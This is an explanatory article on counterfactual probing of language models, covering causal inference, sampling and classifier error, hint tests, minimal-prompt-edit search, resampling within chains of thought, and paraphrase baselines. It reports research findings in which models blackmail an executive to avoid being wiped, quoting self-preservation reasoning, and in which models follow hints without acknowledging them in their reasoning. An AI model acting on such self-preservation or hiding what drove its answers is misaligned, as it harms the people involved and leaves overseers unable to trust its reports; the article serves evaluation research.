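# Counterfactual probing of language models: inferring what a model would have output under a different prompt

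## What it means to say a model would have answered differently

Counterfactual probing is the attempt to work out what a language model would have output if its prompt had been different. The prompt the model received is the original prompt (x), and the imagined replacement is the altered prompt (x*). The two may differ by a word, an instruction, or a circumstance described in the text. People who evaluate or audit models need these answers because they can't tell what caused a response just by reading it. Anyone who claims that a model gave bad advice because of one line in its instructions is also claiming that the advice would have been different without that line.

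In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script containing a function, randomNum(max, min). Of 30 sampled responses, 26 wrongly gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, which left the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The behaviour rate, which is the share of sampled responses to a prompt that show a specified behaviour, therefore fell from 87% to 3%. Concluding that any particular one of the 26 wrong answers would have been right with neutral names goes beyond this measurement, and how far beyond depends on how a language model produces text.

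### From prompt to response

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. It generates text in a loop, which *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) divides between a neural network and a sampler. The network takes the prompt and everything generated so far and computes the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler draws one token at random from that distribution and appends it to the text. The loop repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end.

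The network's raw score for a token is its logit, ℓ. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a setting called temperature, τ, controls how evenly it spreads them:

p(token t) = exp(ℓₜ / τ) / Σᵥ exp(ℓᵥ / τ), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with logits 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the first has a probability of about 73%. This rises to 88% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring token, and the model becomes approximately a function that gives the same response to the same prompt. At any higher temperature, one prompt has many possible responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the text before it, so a different token early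 on can change everything after it. Beckers points out in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that different sampling settings in effect make different models. A comparison between x and x* therefore has to keep the settings fixed.

All the randomness comes from the sampler, and the network's computation is deterministic. The network computes through a stack of layers. At each layer, it produces an activation for each token position, which is a vector of often thousands of numbers. A final linear step turns the last layer's activation at the latest position into the logits. A change in the prompt can affect the response only by changing the activations, which in turn change the next-token distributions that the sampler draws from.

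Researchers also use activations to find out what information about the prompt a model has encoded. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict a property from activations. To build a probe for whether the prompt suggests an answer, for example, researchers would collect activations from prompts with and without a suggestion, label them, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Linear probes fit an assumption that Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, call the linear subspace hypothesis, which holds that concepts such as gender or grammatical number occupy particular directions in the space of activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model's answer causally depends on it.

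### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted such questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes these as seeing, doing and imagining. The case of the misread function includes an example of each level.

| Level | A question about the model |
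|---|---|
| Association | Across logged conversations, how often do responses misstate a function's range when its parameters have names like max and min? |
| Intervention | If someone renames the parameters in this prompt to a and b, how often will the model misstate the range? |
| Counterfactual | This particular response misstated the range. Would it have been correct if the parameters had been a and b? |

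In the notation of *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, the association is P(y | x), the probability of an outcome y given that one observes x. The intervention is P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that somebody set x rather than just observing it. The difference matters when working from logs, because programmers who name their parameters max and min may also paste in longer scripts, and length alone could produce more errors. The counterfactual, in the symbols used here, is P(y* under x* | x, y), the probability of a different outcome y* under the altered prompt x*, given that the original prompt x in fact led to y.

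An old example about the Kennedy assassination shows the difference between association, the bottom level, and counterfactuals, the top level. *CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, uses it to introduce a test of how well models rewrite stories. Given that Kennedy died, if Oswald did not shoot him, then someone else did. This inference by association keeps the death fixed and revises the background to fit. But if Oswald, acting alone, had not shot him, Kennedy would have lived. This counterfactual keeps the background fixed and lets the consequences change.

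Answers at a higher level can settle questions at a lower one, but not the reverse. Even a perfect experiment can't settle a counterfactual question, because nobody can observe how the people who received a drug would have fared without it. Ravfogel and colleagues complain that papers on language models use the word "counterfactual" loosely to describe interventions. They note that an intervention produces new samples unrelated to the recorded one, whereas a counterfactual is a retrospective claim about the recorded sample itself.

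### One occasion, one outcome

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this obstacle the fundamental problem of causal inference. He considers a unit u that could receive either a treatment t or a control c. It has two potential outcomes, Yₜ(u) and Y_c(u), and the causal effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between them. No one can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so no one can observe the effect. For example, if a fourth grader spends the year on a new arithmetic programme, no one can observe the test score that student would have earned that year on the standard one.

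Holland describes two ways around this, both of which rest on assumptions that are usually untestable. The statistical way estimates an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit, by exposing some units to t and others to c, ideally at random, and comparing the means. The scientific way assumes that the unit stays the same from one trial to the next, which requires temporal stability (the response does not depend on when the trial happens) and causal transience (an earlier trial does not affect a later one). A light switch satisfies both well enough that people feel sure what it does after flicking it on and off.

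A language model seems much more like the light switch than the pupil. Chatzi and colleagues describe it as stateless, meaning that it keeps no internal memory of earlier runs. As long as its weights are fixed, one can run the original prompt today and the altered prompt tomorrow, and the first run will not affect the second. A provider that updates the model in between violates temporal stability, and a product that carries memories from one conversation to the next violates causal transience. At temperature zero, statelessness nearly removes Holland's problem, because running the altered prompt shows what the model would have output.

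The comparison with the switch breaks down at a positive temperature, in a way Holland foresaw. He writes that if the light had been flickering for no apparent reason, he might doubt that flicking the switch told him anything. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. If the same text is fed back in, up to and including "blue", the model may thank the user for asking and not mention the sea, even though nothing was edited. So if "blue" is replaced with "purple" and the model no longer mentions the sea, either the edit or the sampling could be the cause. Resetting the random seed does not help here, because the two inputs differ in length and the random numbers no longer fall on the same positions.

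A rerun on the altered prompt is therefore a new sample, and does not show what the recorded response would have been. The phrase "what the model would have answered" can mean two things. The population counterfactual is the distribution of responses the model would give to x*. Reruns estimate it directly, and more reruns improve the estimate, although long free text has so many possible responses that researchers usually estimate only the rate of some specified behaviour. The run-specific counterfactual is what one particular recorded response would have been if the prompt had been x*. Defining it requires specifying what else about that run stays fixed, above all the sampler's random draws, which systems ordinarily do not keep. Beckers rejects the assumption that a counterfactual needs these draws, and holds that for an ideally random sampler the population distribution is already the full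 answer.

If each occasion has a definite outcome under both prompts, the rates under the two prompts limit how often the behaviour could have occurred under both. If Gemma's figures are the true rates, errors under the neutral names make up only 1/30 of occasions, so at most 1/30 of occasions can have an error under both prompts. Of the 26/30 that went wrong originally, at most one in 26 would have gone wrong anyway. Because the edit had such a large effect, it is nearly safe to conclude that any particular wrong answer would not have been wrong with neutral names. Smaller effects leave more uncertainty. If an edit lowers a behaviour rate from 60% to 40%, anywhere from none to two thirds of the occasions that showed the behaviour would still have shown it. The edit might reverse the outcome on every occasion, or it might only remove the behaviour from a third of the occasions that had it.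 No number of reruns can distinguish these possibilities. Holland makes the more general point that when effects vary a good deal between units, the average may be irrelevant to the unit one cares about.

Most evaluation needs only the population counterfactual. Someone deciding whether to delete a line from a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) wants to know how the model will generally behave without it. The run-specific counterfactual comes up when people are arguing about responsibility for a particular past event. Civil courts ask whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's action, and people can similarly ask whether a particular conversation would have been harmful without one line of the prompt.

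### When nobody runs the altered prompt

When the model is available and the prompt is only text, the obvious way to find out what the model would have said is to run it on that prompt, as Karvonen and colleagues note about the predictions they study. In several situations, nobody does this.

The simplest reason to avoid rerunning a model is cost. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) considers models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. Each run is already expensive, and estimating anything from N reruns multiplies that cost by N. To measure how much each part of a prompt mattered, they ran their target model ten times on the prompt and ten times on every version with one segment removed, which takes 130 runs for a prompt of twelve segments. A laboratory can afford this for a dataset, but a deployed system can't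 afford it for every query when deciding whether to abstain or pass the case to a human. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 prompt edits, costs roughly $1–2, which would come to roughly $1–2 million for a million conversations.

A provider may also have withdrawn the model, so that its weights are out of reach and the recorded transcripts are the only evidence. With an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account, the weights may be available while the environment it acted in is not. If the agent has sent messages and people have replied, a rerun from the altered prompt would require those people to be in the same situation as before, and simulating them involves further guesswork.

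A counterfactual is hardest to test when no prompt can reliably create the condition it describes. For example, an evaluator may want to know how a model would behave if it believed it was unobserved. A prompt can state that nobody is watching, but the model may treat that statement as a test or as fiction. If it does, running the prompt more times will not show how the model behaves when it believes it is unobserved.

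These cases differ in how much checking they allow. Where cost is the only barrier, researchers can run a sample of the altered prompts and score a cheaper method against the results. Levy and colleagues train and test their method this way. For a withdrawn model, researchers can only check the method on other models or against runs made before the withdrawal. For a condition that no text produces, there may be no recorded correct answer.

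### Ways of getting an answer

The most direct method is to run the altered prompt many times and compare behaviour rates, checking that the edit changed only what it was meant to change. To estimate what a particular run would have produced, one can replay the sampler's original random draws under the altered prompt. Reweighting uses outputs already on record, weighting each by how probable it would be under the altered prompt.

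Other researchers leave the text alone and edit the activations. Activation patching copies in an activation from a run on another prompt, while *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) trains a module to reproduce the effect of adding or removing part of a prompt. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) instead trains a predictor, an observer model that is given the original conversation with a single response and estimates how often the behaviour would occur after an edit. Karvonen and colleagues ask the model itself, in a follow-up to its own transcript, whether a given edit would have changed its behaviour.

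## Running the altered prompt and comparing response rates

An evaluator who can still run the model can measure the population counterfactual directly. The evaluator first defines a behaviour narrowly enough that two readers would agree on whether a response shows it, such as "gives the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9". The classifier that labels responses can be a person, a keyword rule, a small trained model, or a second language model with written instructions (a judge). The evaluator then draws n responses to each prompt, original and altered, using the same sampling settings, labels them all, and subtracts one behaviour rate from the other.

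### Sampling error and classifier error

Suppose that 18 of 30 responses to the original prompt show the behaviour, and 9 of 30 responses to the altered prompt do. The difference is 0.30, and its standard error is

SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n + p*(1 − p*)/n ],

where p and p* are the two observed rates. Here that is √(0.008 + 0.007), or about 0.12. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, from roughly 0.06 to 0.54. The edit probably lowers the rate, but it might remove nearly all of the behaviour or hardly any of it.

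Small effects need far more samples, because the error shrinks only with the square root of n. For an 80% chance that the 95% interval will exclude zero, each prompt needs about

n = 7.85 × [ p(1 − p) + p*(1 − p*) ] / (p − p*)²

responses, where p and p* are now the true rates.

| True rates under the two prompts | Responses needed per prompt |
|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | about 40 |
| 15% and 5% | about 140 |
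| 50% and 40% | about 385 |
| 50% and 45% | about 1,560 |

With only 30 responses per prompt, an evaluator would detect a drop from 50% to 40% about one time in eight. If the behaviour is rare and none of the 30 responses to a prompt shows it, the estimated standard error for that prompt is zero, which implies that the rate is exactly zero, although a true rate of almost 10% could produce the same result.

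Testing many edits increases the chance of a false positive. If none of 15 edits had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one interval would exclude zero 54% of the time. Retesting the apparently successful edit on fresh samples removes most of this risk. The interval also applies only to the two prompts the evaluator ran. To claim that neutral parameter names reduce errors in general, the evaluator would need to test many different scripts, and more responses to the same script would not help.

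Classifier error behaves differently from sampling error. Let s be the share of true cases that the classifier catches, and f the share of other responses that it wrongly flags. If the true behaviour rate is p, the classifier will on average report

q = f + (s − f)p.

When s and f are the same for both prompts, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by (s − f). A classifier that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would report a true drop of 30 points as 24. The problem is more serious when the edit changes the classifier's error rates. Suppose the true rate is 30% under both prompts, but the altered prompt introduces vocabulary that raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 20%. The classifier will then report 34% and 41%, a false effect of 7 points, and collecting more samples will make that effect look more certain. To correct for this, researchers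 can label some responses to each prompt by hand, estimate s and f separately for each prompt, and solve the equation for p.

### The hint test

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a suggested answer, usually a wrong one, and check whether the model's answer follows the suggestion. They usually also read the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning the model writes before answering, to see whether it mentions the suggestion.

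In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young traces the design to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin and colleagues. They biased prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, by giving the answers in the worked examples a positional pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted systematically, but their explanations never mentioned the bias. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, used six kinds of hint on exam-style questions. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

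Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. For example, one hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another presented an answer as obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint, at temperature 0. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. On average across the six hints, the least susceptible model switched to the hinted answer in 20% of runs and the most susceptible in 45%.

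Some of these switches could be noise. When a model is nearly undecided between two options, any change to the prompt may change its answer, sometimes to the hinted option by chance. One of Young's six conditions gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It only reordered the options so that the target came first, and it produced 186 switches to the target in 5,976 runs (3%). The supposedly stolen answer key produced 3,232 (54%). If incidental changes to a prompt cause switches at about the lower rate, they explain very little of the higher one. A high switch rate is therefore good evidence that the hint affects the model's answers, but a single switch is much weaker evidence that the hint affected the answer to that question. The absence of a switch is also weak evidence that the hint had no effect, because a hint can make the suggested answer much more probable without making it the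 most probable one.

The acknowledgement figures are less secure because they depend heavily on the classifier. Young labelled the same 10,276 influenced responses in two ways. The first method counted a chain of thought as acknowledging the hint if it matched certain phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and sent the rest to a panel of three judge models. The second asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The first method found acknowledgement in 82.6% of responses, and the second in 69.7%. The rates were 97.3% and 53.9% for the professor hint, and 88.4% and 79.4% for the stolen answer key. Models therefore appear to acknowledge the professor hint more often than the stolen key under the first method, but much less often under the second. Young did not check either method against human labels.

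Even a correct label doesn't settle what it means when a chain of thought omits the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have confused false reasoning with incomplete reasoning. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought behind a switched answer left out the hint. When they replaced those chains of thought with an ellipsis, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the written reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

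Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each hinted question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For one model, when the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% at k = 16. They take the rise as a sign that the model had merely been leaving things out, which seems too generous. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 responses would reach 89%, and anyone monitoring the model would still usually see a response that omitted it. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or in visual markers.

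### Searching for the smallest edit

Often an evaluator has no particular edit in mind and wants to know which part of a prompt is responsible for bad responses. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) search for a smallest set of words or sentences whose removal brings a behaviour below a chosen threshold. By "smallest" they mean that removing only part of the set would not be enough, so one prompt can have several such sets, of different sizes.

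Their algorithm first runs the prompt several times, classifies the outputs and combines the results into a score, such as the share of toxic responses. If the score exceeds the threshold, the algorithm replaces one word with underscores, reruns the prompt the same number of times, and repeats this for every word. Any word whose removal brings the score below the threshold counts as an explanation. The algorithm then tries combinations of the remaining words, smaller ones first, and skips any that contain an explanation already found. It stops after five explanations or 60 seconds.

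Like Levy and colleagues' test of prompt segments, the first pass needs a new set of runs for every word. Testing pairs of words takes even more runs, since a 50-word prompt has 1,225 pairs. The authors used 10 samples in most experiments and 100 for toxicity, which was rare.

In one experiment, two small open models, LLaMA 3.1-8B and OLMo-2 1B, wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled the stories as left, centre or right. A headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate led to right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs on each model. For LLaMA, masking "RFK" reduced this to 3 of 10. For OLMo, masking any one of five words reduced it to below the threshold of 5 in 10, and masking one of those words, "to", reduced it to 1 in 10.

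Ten samples are very few for this kind of search. Suppose a headline's true rate is 60% and masking makes no difference. Each masked version would have a 17% chance of scoring below 5 in 10, and a search over twelve words would turn up at least one false explanation almost nine times in ten. Chance alone would rarely produce a score as low as the one for "to", but it is implausible that "to" carries a political slant. The underscores may have disrupted the headline. Checking for that requires a benign baseline, which is the change in output that meaning-preserving edits cause.

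Goethals and colleagues make a more convincing case with headlines they had not searched. They collected the 20 words most often responsible for right-leaning stories and picked 100 new headlines in which these words were most frequent. OLMo wrote right-leaning stories for 49.8% of them, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. The two groups also differ in topic, so the gap might not come from the words. But when the researchers replaced only these words with synonyms, the rate fell to 31.4%.

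Their toxicity result is much weaker. Prompts that GPT-4o-mini built around words from the explanations produced toxic output 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built around random words from the most toxic prompts. If each figure comes from 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about two points, three times the difference.

The search can also find nothing. If a model leans the same way whatever the prompt contains, no removal will bring the score below the threshold. The paper suggests treating this outcome as a sign that the cause lies in the model.

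### Rerunning from a point inside the response

Since each token depends on all the text before it, an evaluator can also cut a response off at any sentence, replace that sentence or let the model write another, and regenerate everything after it. The altered prompt is then the original prompt plus the response up to and including the new sentence. Evaluators can use this method to investigate which step of a long chain of thought led to the answer.

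A simple approach is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer at once. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Thought Anchors* and found that calculations shifted the answers most. They point out that the approach can wrongly make an early plan appear to have no effect. The plan may determine that the model will do a certain calculation 50 sentences later, but a model that has to answer straight after the plan has not done the calculation yet.

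Their alternative lets the model finish. For each sentence Sᵢ in a response, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote some other sentence Tᵢ in its place. The new sentence is often a paraphrase of the old one, which reveals nothing about what the old one contributed. They therefore kept only the continuations in which the two differed in meaning, as measured by the similarity of their numerical representations in a separate model. The importance of the sentence is

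importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ],

where A is the final answer with the sentence kept, and A′ the final answer with it replaced. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical.

On this measure, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt (often by going back on an earlier step) mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 responses by one 14-billion-parameter model to ten maths problems, chosen because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. They needed such problems because no sentence can have much effect on an answer that hardly ever varies, but the ranking may not hold for easier ones. The method also takes a lot of compute, since covering all 144 sentences of an average response would require more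 than 14,000 partial reruns. Where the model nearly always writes the same sentence at a given point, few continuations pass the filter, so the estimate is noisy.

A model may also repeat the removed idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled each time the idea returned and counted the interventions needed before it stopped returning. In their scenario, a model acting as a company's email agent learns that an executive who is about to wipe it is having an affair. They tested four reasoning models, using 20 responses from each that led to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", stopped returning after one to four interventions, and removing them hardly changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail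 had a larger effect.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences were mostly rationalisations, but caution that a method that works only on text can't show what happens inside the model. They also tested the effect of the sentences, not of the shutdown threat itself. Every rerun still contained the emails announcing the shutdown, which could have influenced the model even if it never wrote about survival. Testing whether the threat causes the blackmail would require removing the threat from the prompt.

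Earlier studies usually inserted sentences written by the researchers. The model might never have produced such a sentence at that point, in which case the rerun shows how it reacts to a strange interruption. Macar and colleagues compared several ways of inserting a sentence that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some sentences by hand and took others from another model or from the same model in a different context. For the rest, they sampled many continuations from the insertion point and picked one with the intended meaning. The handwritten and borrowed sentences changed the blackmail rate very little. The sentences sampled at the insertion point changed it much more, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail.

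The text just after the insertion shows a smaller gap. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on it in 24.5% of the blackmail cases, compared with 11.4% for resampled sentences, but the two changed the model's plan about equally often (64.7% and 67.4%). Part of the difference in outcomes may also come from content, because a sentence of doubt that the model wrote for that exact situation is probably more specific than one written in advance. Matching sentences by similarity in meaning is too loose to rule this out. Resampling also fails if the model would never express doubt at a given point. The evaluator then has to insert a sentence from another source or leave the question unanswered.

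Macar and colleagues also used partial reruns to study the effect of hints that a model's response doesn't mention. They asked a model each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. With 100 samples each, the standard error of the difference can reach 7 points, so a few questions may have qualified by chance. For each question, they chose one response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, adding one more sentence each time, and let the model continue.

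The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the reasoning was pasted in, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. So the hint had worked at least partly through the written reasoning, by influencing many small choices. One of these was whether to reconsider, since the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. A reader looking for a single sentence where the model lied might therefore not find one.

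### Whether the rerun model is the same model

All these comparisons assume that only the prompt text changed between runs. One run of each prompt isn't enough to compare them, even at temperature 0, because the same prompt can still produce different responses. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports 80 different responses from 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large Qwen model at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

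The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Other people's traffic can therefore shift the logits slightly, and where two tokens are almost tied, the top one changes. Thinking Machines Lab found that the same batch of requests always gives the same result when a language model generates text, so the differences don't come from the parallel parts of a graphics chip finishing in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought. When the lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, generation with the rewritten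 operations took 42 seconds instead of 26.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that outputs also vary with batch size and with the type and number of graphics chips, and that 32-bit arithmetic largely removes this variation. The problem is especially severe in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists driver and software updates as additional causes. Setting a random seed does not prevent any of this variation, because a seed controls only the sampler's random draws (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

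How much this matters depends on the behaviour being measured. An evaluator checking whether the model mentions Queens would have been misled in fewer than 1% of runs, but one comparing whole responses could have mistaken any of 80 different responses for the effect of an edit. Running each prompt more than once is therefore worthwhile even at temperature 0. At higher temperatures, the sampler's randomness is usually much larger than these rounding effects, and the ordinary standard error covers both if the two prompts run under the same conditions.

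A provider may also replace or adjust a model without changing its name. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged influential hints in 74.8% of cases, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that the served model may have been updated, but also cites more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the published figures are not enough to separate these three explanations.

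If fresh responses to an altered prompt are compared with logged responses to the original, the difference combines the effect of the edit with the effect of anything else that changed in between. The safest design is to rerun the original prompt too, alternating it with the altered one on the same day and with the same model version. Comparing the new responses to the original prompt with the logged ones also tests for drift, but this needs as many samples as any other comparison. With 30 reruns, the test would usually miss a shift of 10 percentage points.

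## Whether the edit changed only what was intended

When an edit changes a behaviour rate, the change reflects the effect of the whole edit, even with plenty of samples and a fixed model version. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters max and min to a and b, they removed two misleading words but also made the names shorter and less descriptive. This was a compound edit, one that changes wording along with the factor it targets. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that every prompt edit is compound, because a prompt must express a fact in particular words, and a model may respond to those words as well as to the fact.

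Shorter names are unlikely to explain a fall as large as the one from 87% to 3%, but many claims about bias rest on much smaller effects. Yang and colleagues took 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions about individual patients, leaving out those where gender was clinically relevant. When they swapped every gendered word, an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. The model changed its answer almost as often, on 14.1% of the questions, when they left gender alone and reworded one randomly chosen sentence, so the 14.9% figure alone doesn't show gender bias.

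### One treatment, several versions

Medical researchers face the same problem. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of surgery by surgeons of differing skill. To speak of "the effect of surgery" on a patient is to assume that it makes no difference who operates. If Yᵤ(a, k) is the outcome for unit u under version k of treatment a, the assumption is that

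Yᵤ(a, k) = Yᵤ(a, k′) for every unit u and any two versions k and k′.

Treatment variation irrelevance fails when a patient's outcome depends on which version of a treatment they receive. The patient then has several potential outcomes under the same treatment, so the effect has no single value. The title question of Hernán's *Does water kill?* (2016) can't be answered without specifying which water, because a glass from a clean tap and a glass from a pump contaminated with cholera have very different effects.

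In a prompt, the treatment might be "the patient is female", and its versions are the different ways of writing this. Suppose a model recommends a clinic visit for 70% of a set of male patients. Changing "Sex: M" to "Sex: F" lowers the rate by 2 percentage points, changing the pronouns lowers it by 6, and changing the first name lowers it by 10. "The effect of the patient's gender" could be any of these figures. Their simple average is 6 points, but the average would be 2.6 points for a hospital that uses the "Sex" field in 90% of its records and each of the other two wordings in 5%.

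An average like this may still be what someone needs. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that a patient who can't choose the surgeon wants to know how surgery turns out across all the surgeons who might operate. In the eAppendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, VanderWeele (2018) describes the effect of such a composite treatment as an average over its versions, weighted by how often each version naturally arises. To estimate this average for a prompt, an evaluator would take wordings from real records instead of using a single template.

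Some epidemiologists reject the demand for a precisely specified treatment. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object that this demand would stop researchers from treating obesity or male gender as causes. Pearl, in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, holds that sex is a cause whether or not anyone can manipulate it, because other variables, such as height, respond to it.

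This dispute matters less for prompts, because the evaluator always changes something definite, the text. The difficulty arises only when the evaluator attributes the result to gender. A hospital that wants to know whether one field in its form changes a model's advice doesn't need to control for wording. A patient whose diagnosis depends on that field has grounds for complaint even if replacing an unrelated word with a synonym would also have changed the diagnosis.

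### A paraphrase as the control

Yang and colleagues use paraphrases as a baseline to separate the effect of the targeted factor from general sensitivity to wording. Their main procedure has five steps.

1. They make the targeted edit and measure the share of tokens it changes. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the original.
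2. They have another model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase the original while changing the same share of tokens, to within half a percentage point. If it fails in 50 attempts, they take the closest paraphrase that changes fewer tokens than the target.
3. They run the model under test on the original, the targeted edit and the paraphrase, and record the probability it gives to each answer option.
4. For each prompt i, they calculate how far each edit moved these probabilities and subtract: Δᵢ = d(original, targeted edit) − d(original, paraphrase).
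5. They use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the average of Δᵢ is above zero. The test statistic is the average divided by its standard error.

The distance d is either the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or a symmetric version of it, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For answer probabilities P and Q, with M as their average,

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₖ P(k) log[ P(k) / Q(k) ]

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M).

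With base-2 logarithms, JSD runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

The paraphrase and the targeted edit need to change the same share of tokens, because paraphrases that change more tokens also flip more answers. Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each of 100 patients could manage at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. A targeted edit would therefore seem less influential than it is when compared with a paraphrase that changes more tokens, and more influential when compared with one that changes fewer.

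The procedure uses probabilities because the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the model's answer changes, misses many real changes. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. "No" becomes three times as likely, but "yes" is still the most probable answer, so the flip rate does not count the change. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two distributions is about 0.02. If the probability of "yes" instead falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the change counts as a flip, even though its JSD is about 70 times smaller.

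An evaluator can detect the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 in one run using the model's probabilities, but would need about 140 responses to each prompt to detect it by sampling. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, JSD reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and a question with a fixed set of answers, so evaluators must use sampled behaviour rates for free text or closed models.

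### How the baseline affects the result

In 2025, Gourabathina and colleagues published MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient descriptions. They reported that changes in gender and writing style affected models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a baseline. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing all signs of it, adding uncertainty ("maybe", "I think") and adding colourful language (exclamations and words such as "really"). Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, answered three yes/no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as laboratory tests.

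With five measures of change, this made 120 tests. To allow for this many, Yang and colleagues divided the usual 5% significance threshold by 12. The edits produced significantly more change than the matched paraphrases in only 5 tests, all for colourful language on the smaller model. Neither gender edit did so on any question.

An easier baseline to exceed is the model's own sampling noise, measured by drawing ten responses to each unchanged prompt. The table shows how many of the six model-question combinations exceeded each baseline. The last column counts a combination if any of the five measures was significant.

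| Edit | More change than repeated sampling | More change than a matched paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gender removed | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Uncertainty added | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Colourful language added | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Some of the drop from 14 combinations to 2 may come from differences between the statistical tests. But the comparison shows that an effect larger than sampling noise is not necessarily due to the targeted factor, since rewording a prompt also changes the output by more than sampling noise.

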